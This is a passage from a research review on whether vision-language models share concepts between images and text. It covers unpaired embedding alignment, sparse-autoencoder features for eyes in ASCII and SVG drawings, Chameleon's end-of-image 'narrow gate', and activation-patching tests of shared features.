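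3. Use these matches to guess which pictures and captions belong together, and find the rotation that best carries the pictures onto their guessed captions.
4. Guess the pairs again from the rotated vectors, and repeat.

A rotation leaves the distances between pictures unchanged, so it can't reshape the image space to suit the text as a trained connector can. The error is the share of captions that ranked above a picture's true caption. It averaged 15.4% over 21 combinations of models, where chance is 50%. CLIP, which trained on 400 million pairs, had an error of 0.06%. The rotations were still accurate enough to tell broad subjects apart, and they classified 47.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

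The search often fails, however. When *From Pairwise to Collective* tested this approach with a partly different set of encoders, 68 of 105 runs had an error above 0.05. The paper's own method pools seven vision encoders into one space and three text encoders into another, then looks for a single rotation between the two spaces. The average error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099, and no run failed. Pooling needs no image-text pairs because the vision encoders all process the same pictures and the text encoders all process the same texts. The method also made the image and text arrangements more alike, with a CKA of 0.73 compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for single encoders. Perhaps each encoder has its own distortions, which partly cancel out in the pool.

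*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports the opposite result. Three standard methods that use no pairs did little better than chance at retrieving captions for Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, and the paper concludes that images and text have too little structure in common. That conclusion is probably too general, because in *From Pairwise to Collective* the unpooled runs that succeeded ranked a correct caption first for 12.2% of Flickr30k pictures, and pooling raised this to 26.3%. Images and text seem to share structure in some encoders, but it is hard to find, and Schnaus and colleagues note that starting the search from random guesses yields little signal.

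None of these matches can result from a connector trained on captions. But people wrote the captions while looking at similar pictures, so the pictures and captions both reflect what people photograph and consider worth mentioning. A collection with many pictures of dogs will also have many captions about dogs, and such frequencies could help an algorithm match the clusters. Schnaus and colleagues reduced this concern in their 2026 study by also recovering coarse structure when the pictures and captions came from different collections.

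Some agreement between images and text may not depend on learning. In the 2025 study, Schnaus and colleagues found that agreement fell steadily as they scrambled more of the true matches, and they note that this also held for networks with random weights. Two beach scenes have similar colours and their captions use similar words, which may be enough to produce a little agreement without any concept of a beach. This alone can't explain the accuracy on ten classes, but studies should report an untrained baseline with every such result.

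### Eyes in drawings, code and prose

The studies above compare whole arrangements. At Anthropic, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude models to study individual features. They gave the models pictures as text, some as ASCII art, which builds a picture out of typed characters, and others as SVG files, whose code describes shapes such as circles and curves. They removed any comments or descriptions that would have identified a face or its parts.

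One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 was active for the "@" signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, the circles used as eyes in an SVG face, and descriptions of eyes in several languages. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, features for eyes, mouths and noses responded to both an SVG dog and the ASCII face. These inputs reach the model as text, so they don't pass through a vision encoder or connector.

The responses also depended on context. An "@" activated the eye feature when it followed the first lines of a head, but not by itself. An SVG circle activated it only after a larger circle had established the face. This suggests that the model interprets a shape by its role in the drawing, rather than the feature merely recognising certain characters. Changing the features could also change what the model drew. When the researchers suppressed a "say smile" feature, Sonnet 4.5 drew a frowning face, and at half strength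 it drew a straight mouth. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

A feature that responds to a circle in code, an "@" and the word "eye" is good evidence that one feature can serve several formats without a connector, because the three have no surface form in common. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because all the inputs are text and the model was trained on text in which drawings often occur beside descriptions. SVG files on the web have labels such as "left eye", and ASCII faces appear in conversations about faces. Even though the test drawings had their labels removed, training could have rewarded the model for linking a drawing to its name, much as caption training rewards a connector for doing so. The "say smile" feature is explicitly tied to a word, since it is active where "smile" is a likely next word.

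Some errors suggest that the features rely on the order of the code as well as the geometry. In a hand-drawn SVG dog, no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose's line of code after the eyes. In another dog, when they moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to a red collar. A language model processes code from beginning to end, so it may have lacked the context to recognise the nose when it came before the eyes. The features reflect the model's current interpretation of a shape, which can be wrong.

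Tarng and colleagues present these findings as preliminary and chose their examples, so the share of features that work this way is unknown. Sonnet 4.5 also accepts photographs, and training on them may have contributed to the features. A next step would be to display the SVG dog as an image and check whether the same eye feature responds, preferably alongside a model that has never trained on images.

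### How far this answers the charge of imposed alignment

The results without image-text pairs rule out the claim that connector training creates all of the correspondence between images and text. Image-only and text-only models already agree on broad categories, and a rotation is sometimes enough to use that agreement. If a dog patch in LLaVA activates features for animals rather than vehicles, the connector may largely have found a match that already existed. This favours the view that images reuse text concepts, because it explains how a small connector can reach so many suitable concepts in a frozen language model.

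The case is much weaker for fine distinctions. Going from "some kind of animal" to "whippet" requires the kind of detail on which vision and language models agree least, and the connector probably learns most of that correspondence from its training on captions. A connector also does not automatically use the structure the two models share, as Krojer and colleagues' "top" or "bottom" model showed.

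A similar arrangement is also not the same as a shared concept. CLIP ranks the right caption close to the top on average, yet Herbst and colleagues found that its images and captions have less neighbour overlap than those of the best separately trained models. Neighbour overlap therefore does not measure how readily one vector can replace another.

An artificial model whose vectors have four numbers illustrates the difference. It represents a dog by the values 1 and 2 and a cat by 1 and 3, but it puts image values in the first two places and text values in the last two. The photograph of a dog is then (1, 2, 0, 0) and the word "dog" is (0, 0, 1, 2). Every distance between two images equals the distance between the matching words, so neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1. Yet every image vector is perpendicular to every word vector, and the model could process the two halves with separate weights.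 It would then have two separate concepts of a dog, but no comparison of how the images and words are arranged could distinguish it from a model with a single shared concept.

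## Models trained on images and text together

If connector training produces the overlap between image and text features, natively multimodal models should have less of it, because there was no finished text model for their image features to fit. The most detailed comparison did find less overlap in native models. But these models also took in images in a different form and learned to generate them, which could explain the difference. Some studies that seem to disagree use "native" for models with quite different training histories.

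### What counts as native

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) define native models strictly, as models that learn from images and text from scratch, without a pretrained language model or an encoder trained to match text, and can generate both. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) require only joint training from scratch, and their models take in images but generate only text. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, Zhu and Wu (2026) define native models by how images enter them. Their definition can include encoder-free models, which take in image patches without a separate vision encoder, even those that began as language models.

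Zhu and Wu don't report the starting points of the three models they call native: SOLO, EVE and SAIL. All three appear to have started from language models trained on text, EVE from Vicuna and the other two from Mistral.

Other models are harder to classify. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to generate both images and text, but usually fed them images through a frozen encoder, SigLIP 2, that had already learned from captions. *Gestalt* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3.8 as pretrained from scratch on mixed data. The paper's own model, also called Gestalt, started from the language model LLaDA, as did a similar model, Lumina-DiMOO.

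| Models | Starting language model | Image input | Generates images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon, Emu3 | none | codes for small areas | yes |
| Tong and colleagues' models | none | usually a caption-trained encoder | yes |
| Wu and colleagues' models | none | raw patches | no |
| Qwen3.8 | reportedly none | not stated | not stated |
| SOLO, EVE, SAIL | apparently Mistral or Vicuna | raw patches | no |
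| Gestalt, Lumina-DiMOO | LLaDA | codes for small areas | yes |
| Janus, VILA-U | DeepSeek-LLM, LLaMA-2 | caption-trained encoder | yes |
| LLaVA, Pixtral, Cambrian, Qwen3-VL | various | separate encoder and connector | no |

Only the models in the first four rows are native in the sense of learning from images and text together from the start.

### Separate regions and a single gate

Serra and colleagues compared Chameleon (7 and 34 billion parameters) and Emu3 (8 billion) with LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. In Chameleon and Emu3, a tokeniser replaces each small area of a picture with one of a fixed set of codes that capture local features, and the model learns to predict the next code as it predicts the next word. Emu3's developers had released separate versions for generating and understanding images, so Serra's team fine-tuned the generating version to do both, using about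 190,000 examples.

They first measured the modality gap on 10,000 captioned photographs. In both Chameleon models, the median cosine between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, it fell from about 0.2 to about 0. In LLaVA, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U followed a similar pattern.

The researchers also grouped the vectors into clusters and calculated how well the clusters separated images from text:

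homogeneity = 1 − H(type | cluster) / H(type)

H(type) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a random vector comes from an image or from text. H(type | cluster) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector's cluster. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 at every layer, which means every cluster held only one type of vector. LLaVA's score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the later layers.

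A score of 0.6 still means fairly little mixing. With equal numbers of image and text vectors, H(type) is 1 bit, so 0.4 bits of uncertainty remain. If all the clusters were equally mixed, each would be about 92% one type and 8% the other.

Neither measure shows whether a model has a shared concept of a dog. LLaVA's rising cosine could come partly from the language model's weights, which Wang, Wang and Ding found can push even random noise and text towards common directions. Chameleon could have a shared feature despite its low cosine. In the earlier five-number example, the dog photograph and the word "dog" had a cosine of only 1/101 because the numbers marking them as image and text were so large. Subtracting the average photograph from the photographs and the average word from the words removes those markers and turns both dog vectors into (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0), giving a cosine of 1. Serra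 and colleagues don't report cosines with the averages removed, so their results show that the model represents images and text separately, but not that it represents their concepts separately.

In Chameleon and Emu3, image content reaches the text through a special end-of-image token that follows each picture. In layers 2 to 6 of Chameleon-7B, this token received 40 to 50% of the attention that text positions gave to the whole image. In LLaVA, the equivalent token received 10 to 20% in the first 13 layers and less than 10% after that.

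The researchers tested which tokens held information about a picture's content by taking 10,000 photographs of 100 kinds of animal and checking how many of each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours showed the same kind. At Chameleon's end-of-image token, more than 40% did. Its ordinary image tokens held some of this information in the early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10. The last ordinary image token received 66 to 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers but carried almost no information about the animal, so heavy attention alone doesn't show that a token matters. In LLaVA, the ordinary image tokens kept the information through all the layers.

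Next, the researchers stopped text positions from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the ordinary image tokens. The table gives scores for answering questions about photographs (VQAv2) and for captioning COCO photographs.

| Model | Questions: normal | End-of-image blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions: normal | End-of-image blocked | Image tokens blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
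| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Chameleon could hardly caption pictures without the end-of-image token, which Serra and colleagues call a "narrow gate", but it kept more than half of its captioning score without direct access to the ordinary image tokens. Emu3 seems to use both kinds of token. Contrary to the researchers' summary, blocking the ordinary image tokens hurt its answers to questions more than blocking the end-of-image token did.

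The zeros for LLaVA and Janus are also suspicious. Pixtral and VILA-U still scored almost 0.4 on the same questions, presumably by guessing, so blocking the image tokens in LLaVA and Janus may have disrupted their ability to answer at all.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the end-of-image token's vector with the one from a picture of a different animal. With the best choice of layer, Chameleon favoured the other animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%, while LLaVA's answers didn't change. The gate is learned, and further training can undo it. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, performance without the token was close to normal.

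These results show that a model can use visual content in its answers even if its image and text vectors stay in separate regions throughout. Understanding images therefore doesn't require the late mixing seen in LLaVA. That mixing could be a by-product of starting with a text model, which would be consistent with imposed alignment.

The results don't rule out learned abstraction in Chameleon, because a shared concept could form at the end-of-image token. Photographs with similar vectors at that token also tended to have similar captions, as measured by a separate text encoder. But Serra and colleagues transplanted vectors only between pictures, and didn't check whether the end-of-image token after a dog photograph activates the same features as the word "dog".

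### Three possible causes of the separation

Serra and colleagues suggest three reasons for the separation in Chameleon and Emu3. Learning to generate images may encourage a model to keep image and text vectors apart. Joint training from scratch may let each type of vector develop its own region, whereas a model that began with text keeps a geometry suited to text. Finally, codes for local image detail are less closely related to words than the output of an encoder trained on captions.

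Janus and VILA-U provide evidence on the first of these. Both learned to generate images, but their image and text vectors mixed in late layers and they had no narrow gate. Learning to generate images is therefore not enough to cause the separation. VILA-U is the better evidence, because Janus uses separate pathways for interpreting and generating images. Unlike Chameleon, both models started from language models and received image features from encoders trained with text. Because both differences are present in each model, comparing them with Chameleon can't establish whether its training history or its image input matters more.

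Yang and colleagues compared three more models by plotting image and text vectors from layer 24 for captioned pictures. Lumina-DiMOO had started from a language model, but its image and text vectors formed clearly separate groups, so starting from a language model doesn't guarantee mixing. The vectors were much more mixed in Gestalt, which started from the same language model and also represents pictures as codes.

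Qwen3.8 was in between: its text and images overlapped somewhat, but much of the text lay apart from the images. That would make it less separated than Chameleon despite its reported training from scratch. However, Yang and colleagues give no overlap score, so this comparison rests on how a plot looks. They also used an unofficial distilled copy of Qwen3.8, because its developers had not released a 9-billion-parameter version, and the copy's additional training may have changed the overlap.

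The mixing in Gestalt could also simply be caption content that the image tokens picked up, if Yang and colleagues fed in each picture together with its caption. Models such as GPT process tokens from left to right, so an image token can't take in information from a caption that follows it, but Gestalt and Lumina-DiMOO let information flow in both directions.

After training on images, Gestalt's word vectors kept almost the same arrangement as LLaDA's, with a CKA of 0.995, compared with 0.439 for Lumina-DiMOO. The word vectors therefore changed less in the more mixed model. Gestalt seems to have fitted images into an arrangement that came from text, which is closer to reusing text concepts than to learned abstraction. But the word vectors are only the model's input, and the later layers may have changed more.

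The overlap between image and text features can also increase without captioned pictures. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compared a model's image and text vectors at the last layer before and after visual pretraining. Several measures of alignment improved, including CKA and the number of shared neighbours. The training used no image-text pairs, so no caption loss could have imposed that alignment directly. However, the inputs were documents, so the picture and the text contained the same words. The model may have learned to read, which would align the picture and text without a shared concept of what the words describe.

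### Earlier changes in encoder-free models

Zhu and Wu reach a seemingly different conclusion about native models. They find that image and text representations adapt to each other from the early layers in SOLO, EVE and SAIL, whereas text changes first and images later in two versions of LLaVA-NeXT and in Cambrian. They used CKA to compare the vectors at each layer with those at the start for 10,000 image-text pairs. The image vectors kept most of their original arrangement through the early layers of LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, but began to change much sooner in SOLO, EVE and SAIL.

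This difference would likely appear even if text had no influence on the image vectors. A picture reaching LLaVA's language model has already been through all or most of a vision encoder. In an encoder-free model, the main network has to do that work itself, including combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects, so the image vectors have to change in its early layers. Comparing a layer with the starting point also measures only how far the vectors have moved, not whether they have moved towards text.

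Zhu and Wu checked whether the early layers matter by adding random noise to the internal vectors. They then tested the models on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark about images:

| Model | No noise | Noise in layers 0–7 | Noise in layers 16–32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 66.5 | 53.1 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 66.5 | 53.4 | 47.0 |
| Cambrian | 75.9 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
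| SAIL | 70.1 | 49.5 | 58.6 |
| EVE | 52.3 | 29.9 | 38.6 |
| SOLO | 67.7 | 43.6 | 56.8 |

Noise in early layers did more damage than noise in late layers in all three encoder-free models, and the reverse was true in the other three. This is good evidence that encoder-free models do important processing in their early layers, but it could again be ordinary visual processing.

In another test, Zhu and Wu hid the few text tokens that received the most attention from image positions. Scores on the object-presence benchmark POPE fell by 43 to 50 points for LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, and by 31 to 35 for EVE and SOLO. Hiding heavily used tokens might damage any language model, and they report no comparison with randomly chosen tokens.

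Their results are compatible with those of Serra and colleagues, because CKA can be high even when image and text vectors occupy separate regions. In Cambrian, the CKA between images and text was 0.43 at layer 1, 0.34 at layer 15 and 0.74 at layer 30. The two studies also examined different kinds of model. If SOLO, EVE and SAIL did start from language models, they provide little evidence about joint training from scratch and better evidence about what happens without a vision encoder.

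### Separate experts in a jointly trained model

Tong and colleagues trained their models from scratch because the knowledge already in a pretrained language model makes it hard to tell what multimodal training adds. Many of the models were mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. Training can therefore determine how much images and text share weights.

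The researchers examined a model with 13.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of which are active for each token. It had 256 experts per layer and was trained on a trillion tokens of text and visual data. They classified each expert as text, vision or multimodal based on the tokens the router sent it.

Most experts specialised in text, particularly in the early layers, while the later layers had more vision and multimodal experts. Tong and colleagues describe this as processing images and text separately first and integrating them later. The specialisation developed even though training included a term that encouraged equal use of all experts.

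A simpler design gave images and text entirely separate feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. The model improved at both predicting text and generating images. Perplexity, a measure of error at predicting text, fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and a score for image generation rose from 0.45 to 0.47. If images and text mostly needed the same computations, separate weights would probably help less or even do harm.

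Separate experts can still represent the same concepts, because all the experts in a layer add their output to the same residual stream. A vision expert and a text expert could both add the same "dog" direction. Conversely, a multimodal expert could respond to dogs in pictures and to commas in text. Routing shows which weights process a token but not which features they produce. Applying a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream after these layers would test for shared features more directly.

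There was much more sharing between two visual tasks, describing pictures and generating them. The same experts were most active in both, with a correlation of at least 0.90 at every layer. The researchers measured which experts processed the image tokens, so the result mainly shows shared visual processing rather than sharing with language, even though descriptions require words.

Adding text also improved image generation when the researchers held the amount of visual data constant. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of other data, such as plain text, answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Adding visual data had little effect on text prediction. Even in a jointly trained model, language seems to help vision more than vision helps language. That fits the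 view that the model learns many concepts from text and then applies them to images. Better reading could also explain the gains, since both visual tests involve written prompts or questions.

### What images add to text-only tasks

If images help form a concept, a model trained on images and text should handle that concept differently from one trained only on text, even when the input is only text. Spatial questions are a natural test because images contain a lot of information about where things are.

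In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu and colleagues trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without another 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. The largest models used 3 billion parameters per token. Average performance on 16 text benchmarks was about the same either way. But the models trained on images did better on written questions about mazes and maps, and their advantage grew with size. These models also trained on 30% more tokens, including many captions, so the images might not have caused the improvement.

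Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, removed that confound. They again trained pairs of models from scratch, but gave both models in a pair the same text in the same order. One model also received the pictures, and the other received a fixed, meaningless vector in place of every image patch. The models had no pretrained vision encoder and were trained only to predict text.

On 15 text-only benchmarks of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.25% when trained with images and 39.87% when trained without them. Images helped at five of the six model sizes, but the benefit didn't grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 percentage points for the second-smallest model and about 1.2 points for the second- and third-largest. Most of the ability evidently came from size and text, since the score without images rose from 15.10% in the smallest model to 39.87% in the largest.

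The effect of adding images depended on the type of question. Over the training of the largest model, images added an average of 2.9 points on locating objects, 3.0 on navigation and 5.2 on planning with symbols. On spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was within 0.6 points of zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the first three tasks require a model to track an arrangement or update it step by step, while facts or explicit rules may be enough for the others.

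Some of the individual differences are small, so the consistent advantage across model sizes is more persuasive than any single score. In the harder version of a block-stacking task, the largest model solved 64 of 385 problems with images and 50 without. That is a difference of 3.6 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 2.6 points if the two sets of answers were independent. Wu and colleagues also caution that their fits don't show whether the results would hold with other random seeds.

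This is some of the best evidence for learned abstraction, because the text was identical and the benefit appeared on questions without images. Training on images must have changed something that the model also uses for text. It might be a concept such as "left of", formed partly from pictures, or a more general skill at tracking several things at once. The second possibility is quite plausible, because training on images helped with planning but didn't consistently help with spatial relations. Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Since they already have matched pairs of models, an obvious next step would be to compare the features for spatial words within a pair.

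The blank vectors may also be a problem. A model that reads "the cup is to the left of the plate" after a blank picture can only learn to guess the arrangement. Blank vectors also make the input less varied, which might matter in itself. A third model trained on real pictures paired with the wrong text would help separate these effects from those of seeing the right picture.

### How image training can change the handling of symbols

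A smaller experiment shows why variety might matter. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a 12-layer transformer on a simple text task. The input lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, then labels each shape. The model must find the label for a given colour. If the circle is item A, the answer for "red" is item A.

The model learned this perfectly for up to eight shapes, the most it encountered in training. On longer lists, its average accuracy was 37.2%. The researchers then trained it on the same task, still with at most eight shapes, first using pictures instead of written descriptions and then using a mixture of 20% pictures and 80% text. Its average accuracy on longer lists in text rose to 69.5%, across 12 runs with three different frozen image encoders, one of which had been trained without labels or captions.

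Buzeta and colleagues traced the improvement to a change in how the model linked colours with shapes. It could do this by position, finding that red is first on the list and then retrieving whatever shape is first, or by content, finding the shape that belongs with red wherever it appears. To tell these methods apart, the researchers built pairs of inputs in which the two lead to different answers, and copied internal activations from one input into the other. In the final layer, the model trained only on text relied almost entirely on position, while the model also trained on images relied mainly on content.

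They suggest that pictures made counting positions useless because a red circle can appear anywhere in an image. The model then had to match by content, and it kept doing so when it returned to text. Here, training on images clearly changed a computation that the model uses for text. But what changed is a general method for looking things up, and the model need not have learned anything visual about circles.

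The benefit may not require images. When Buzeta and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens between the written descriptions, accuracy on long lists rose from 37.2% to 57.5% without any images. Combining these tokens with image training raised it to 83.6%. Images therefore helped beyond the effect of the tokens alone, but part of the benefit came from making positions less reliable. The researchers raise the possibility that text with suitably varied positions could have the same effect as images.

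They also compared three generations of Qwen language models with their vision-language versions on a similar text task, in which the model had to find where the person who likes a certain food lives. The last two columns show how strongly each model relied on content relative to position.

| Generation | Accuracy: language model | Accuracy: vision-language model | Content to position: language model | Content to position: vision-language model |
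| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The change is in the same direction each time, but it is large only for Qwen3. Qwen3-VL's additional training included a lot of text as well as images, so the images may not explain its improvement. Both the small transformer and the Qwen models learned text first, so these results show what later image training can change in a text model, not how a concept forms when images are present from the start.

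### Changing only the order of training

Overlap could depend on whether a model starts from a language model, whether its image input comes from an encoder trained on captions, and whether it learns to generate images. The models discussed here cover at least seven of the eight combinations of these properties. The exception is a model trained from scratch that uses a caption-trained encoder and produces only text. But the studies used different measures on models that also differed in size and data, so their results are not a controlled comparison.

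A better experiment would compare two models that differ only in the order of training. One would learn from text and captioned pictures together throughout, and the other would learn from the text first and the captioned pictures afterwards. Both would have the same size, data and loss, and both would take in raw image patches, so that no encoder could bring in alignment from earlier training on captions.

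Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which would give late images less influence, so the rate should stay constant for most of the run. Both models should finish with the same short stage of mixed data, because otherwise the second model would end its training on only pictures and captions. Repeating the training with several random seeds would measure how much two models differ when their training order is the same.

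Researchers could train a third model on the text first, then freeze its language weights and train a connector on the pictures. This would show how much of the second model's overlap depends on changing the language model. Repeating the experiment with a loss that also rewards generating images would test another possible cause that Serra and colleagues name.

Tong and colleagues came fairly close to this comparison. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount plus 520 billion tokens of visual and mixed data, then fine-tuned both to answer questions about images. The jointly trained model gave better answers with every type of image input they tried. But it had trained on twice as many tokens and far more pictures, so the order of training was not the only difference. The researchers also compared only the models' accuracy, not their internal features.

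In the controlled version, a copy of the text-first model saved just before its first picture would show which concepts had formed from text alone. If pictures later activate the features for those concepts and leave them nearly unchanged, the model is reusing text concepts. If the jointly trained model develops different features for visual ideas such as shape or position, and uses them for both images and text, that would favour learned abstraction. If the two models end up with the same features, the order of training matters little, and findings from text-first models would be a better guide to native models than they now appear.

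## Whether a shared feature does the same work for images and text

A feature can be active for both a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" without having the same effect in each case. Later layers might use it at the word's position to infer that the animal barks, but use some other part of the vector at an image position. Shared activity is weaker evidence of a shared concept than shared function would be. Researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's behavior changes to study function.

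### Removing, adding and swapping

Ablation removes a feature to test what the model uses it for. If the feature's direction is the unit vector **d**, the researcher replaces a vector **x** with **x** − (**d** · **x**)**d**, which has no component along **d**. If the model then gets worse at questions about dogs in both pictures and text, the feature matters for both, but it could matter in different ways.

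Steering adds the direction, giving **x** + α**d**, as in VISTA's object replacements. It shows what a feature can make the model do, but a large α can produce an effect that the feature never has in ordinary use.

A swap, also called activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another, so the copied activation has a strength that the model produces by itself. Serra and colleagues swapped end-of-image tokens between two pictures. A stricter test of a shared feature copies its activation from a text run into an image run, and then does the reverse.

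Suppose a model receives a photograph of a dog, and its dog feature has an activation of 2.5 at the image tokens that cover the animal. In a separate text run, the cat feature has an activation of 3 at the last word of "The animal is a cat". The researcher changes each of those image tokens to

**x**′ = **x** − 2.5**d**(dog) + 3**d**(cat)

and leaves everything else about the picture as it was. The model has to answer in one word, because otherwise it could write "cat" first and then reason from its own text. For the reverse swap, the researcher copies the cat feature's activation from a photograph into the sentence "The animal is a dog". These are the results to expect:

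| Swap and question | Imposed alignment, with no general concept | Reuse of a text concept | Learned abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text to image: what animal is this? | "Cat" | "Cat" | "Cat" |
| Text to image: what sound does it make? | Still "bark", or nonsense | "Meow" | "Meow" |
| Image to text: a visual property that text seldom mentions | No reliable answer | No reliable answer | The cat's |

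A swap can also work in part. Let s be the model's score for "meow" minus its score for "bark". The share of the effect that the swap carries over is

(s(swapped) − s(dog)) / (s(cat) − s(dog))

If s is −4 for the dog photograph, 4 for a cat photograph and 2 after the swap, then the swap moves s by 6 of the 8 points between the two photographs, a share of 75%. A swap from an unrelated word such as "teapot" should give a share near zero. Each of the published experiments covers part of this test.

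### Different components for matching tasks

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether a model uses the same components to count bananas in a picture as to count the word "banana" in a list. They built five such pairs of tasks, including arithmetic and facts about famous people, and tested Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3. For each task they looked for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that could largely reproduce the model's performance. To test a candidate set, they let the components in the set run normally and replaced every other component's activation with its activation from a prompt with a different answer. The set passed if the model kept more than 80% of its preference for the right answer.

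Overlap here is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, corrected for chance. It averaged 18%. There was almost no overlap at the positions that held the picture or its text equivalent. Overlap was 12% at the positions of the question, even though the words there were nearly the same for both, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

These percentages understate the overlap because the circuits differ in size. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of a model's components and the image circuits 15%. Even if every component of the text circuit were also in the image circuit, the overlap before correction would be only 7/15, or 47%.

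Nikankin and colleagues also exchanged parts of the circuits between the image and text tasks. For example, they ran the image task with the components that the text task had needed at the question positions. The model did nearly as well with exchanged components at the question and answer positions, but at the picture's positions they did no better than random ones.

This exchange replaces one list of components with another but doesn't move any activations, so low overlap is compatible with shared features, as with the separate experts in Tong and colleagues' models. The result does show that models process a picture and its description with different components before using common ones to answer. Gemma 3 followed the same pattern even though its language model had trained on images from an early stage, so adding a connector to a finished text model can't be the only cause.

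### Moving late image activations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues suspected that image tokens come to resemble text too late, after the model has already copied most of their content to other positions. So they ran each picture through the model, saved the image tokens from a later layer, and ran the picture again with the saved tokens inserted at an earlier layer. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene.

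The researchers chose the best of several hundred combinations of layers for each model and task, apparently using the same pictures on which they measured the gain, so luck may account for some of it. The best source layer was not always a late one; for arithmetic in Qwen2-VL, it was layer 11 of 28.

Moving the vectors back also gives them extra processing, because they pass through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers did the same with text prompts, and the gain was smaller than for images in roughly 79% of cases. But in text, Qwen2-VL already solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems and all three models judged at least 97% of moods correctly, so accuracy had little room to improve. Repeating the move several times usually lowered accuracy, which is better evidence against the extra-processing explanation. The experiment makes it plausible that text-like image tokens would help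 if they were available earlier, but it doesn't show that their similarity to text causes the gain.

### Whether late layers read the image tokens

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, moved activations in the opposite direction. In PaliGemma, which has 18 layers numbered from 0, they replaced the vectors in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4. They did this separately for the image positions and the text positions, using the question "How many objects are in the image?"

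They measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities p for the next word and its probabilities q after the change:

KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

The measure is zero if nothing changes. It averaged 0.20 for image positions and 34.23 for text positions. The contrast was also large in two other models, with 0.01 for images and 11.36 for text in Qwen2-VL-2B, and 0.28 and 40.89 in PaliGemma2-10B. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image tokens arrive with their meaning already formed and change little, whereas text needs the full depth of the network.

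A divergence of 0.20 is small compared with 34.23, but not negligible. For example, the divergence is 0.19 if the model first gives "two" a probability of 80% and "three" 20%, and then gives each 50%. The divergence for Qwen2-VL is much closer to zero.

A more serious difficulty is that the late layers may make little use of the image positions. The model produces its answer from the last text position, so a change at an image position can affect the answer only if a later attention layer copies it to the text positions. When the replacement is made in layers 15 to 17, only the last two or three layers can do this. If earlier layers have already copied the information needed for the answer, a researcher could put almost anything into the image positions without changing it. The test in which Rajaram and colleagues zeroed LLaVA-NeXT's late image tokens also suggested that late layers make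 little use of them.

Other results from PaliGemma fit this explanation in part. Putting the early image vectors into the middle layers gave a larger divergence, 0.89, as expected if the model reads images mostly there. But attention to the image tokens peaked at layer 16, so the late layers don't ignore them altogether. Serra and colleagues' results showed that attention alone doesn't settle where the model reads images. A simple control would be to put another picture's tokens or random vectors into layers 15 to 17. If the divergence stayed near 0.20, the original result would not be evidence about whether image tokens keep their meaning.

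The text figure has a different problem. The text positions that Shanbhag and colleagues overwrote included the last one, which is used to predict the model's answer. Overwriting it in effect applied the logit lens to an early vector, from about layer 4, so a large divergence was almost certain whatever happened at the other text positions. A fairer comparison would leave the last position unchanged.

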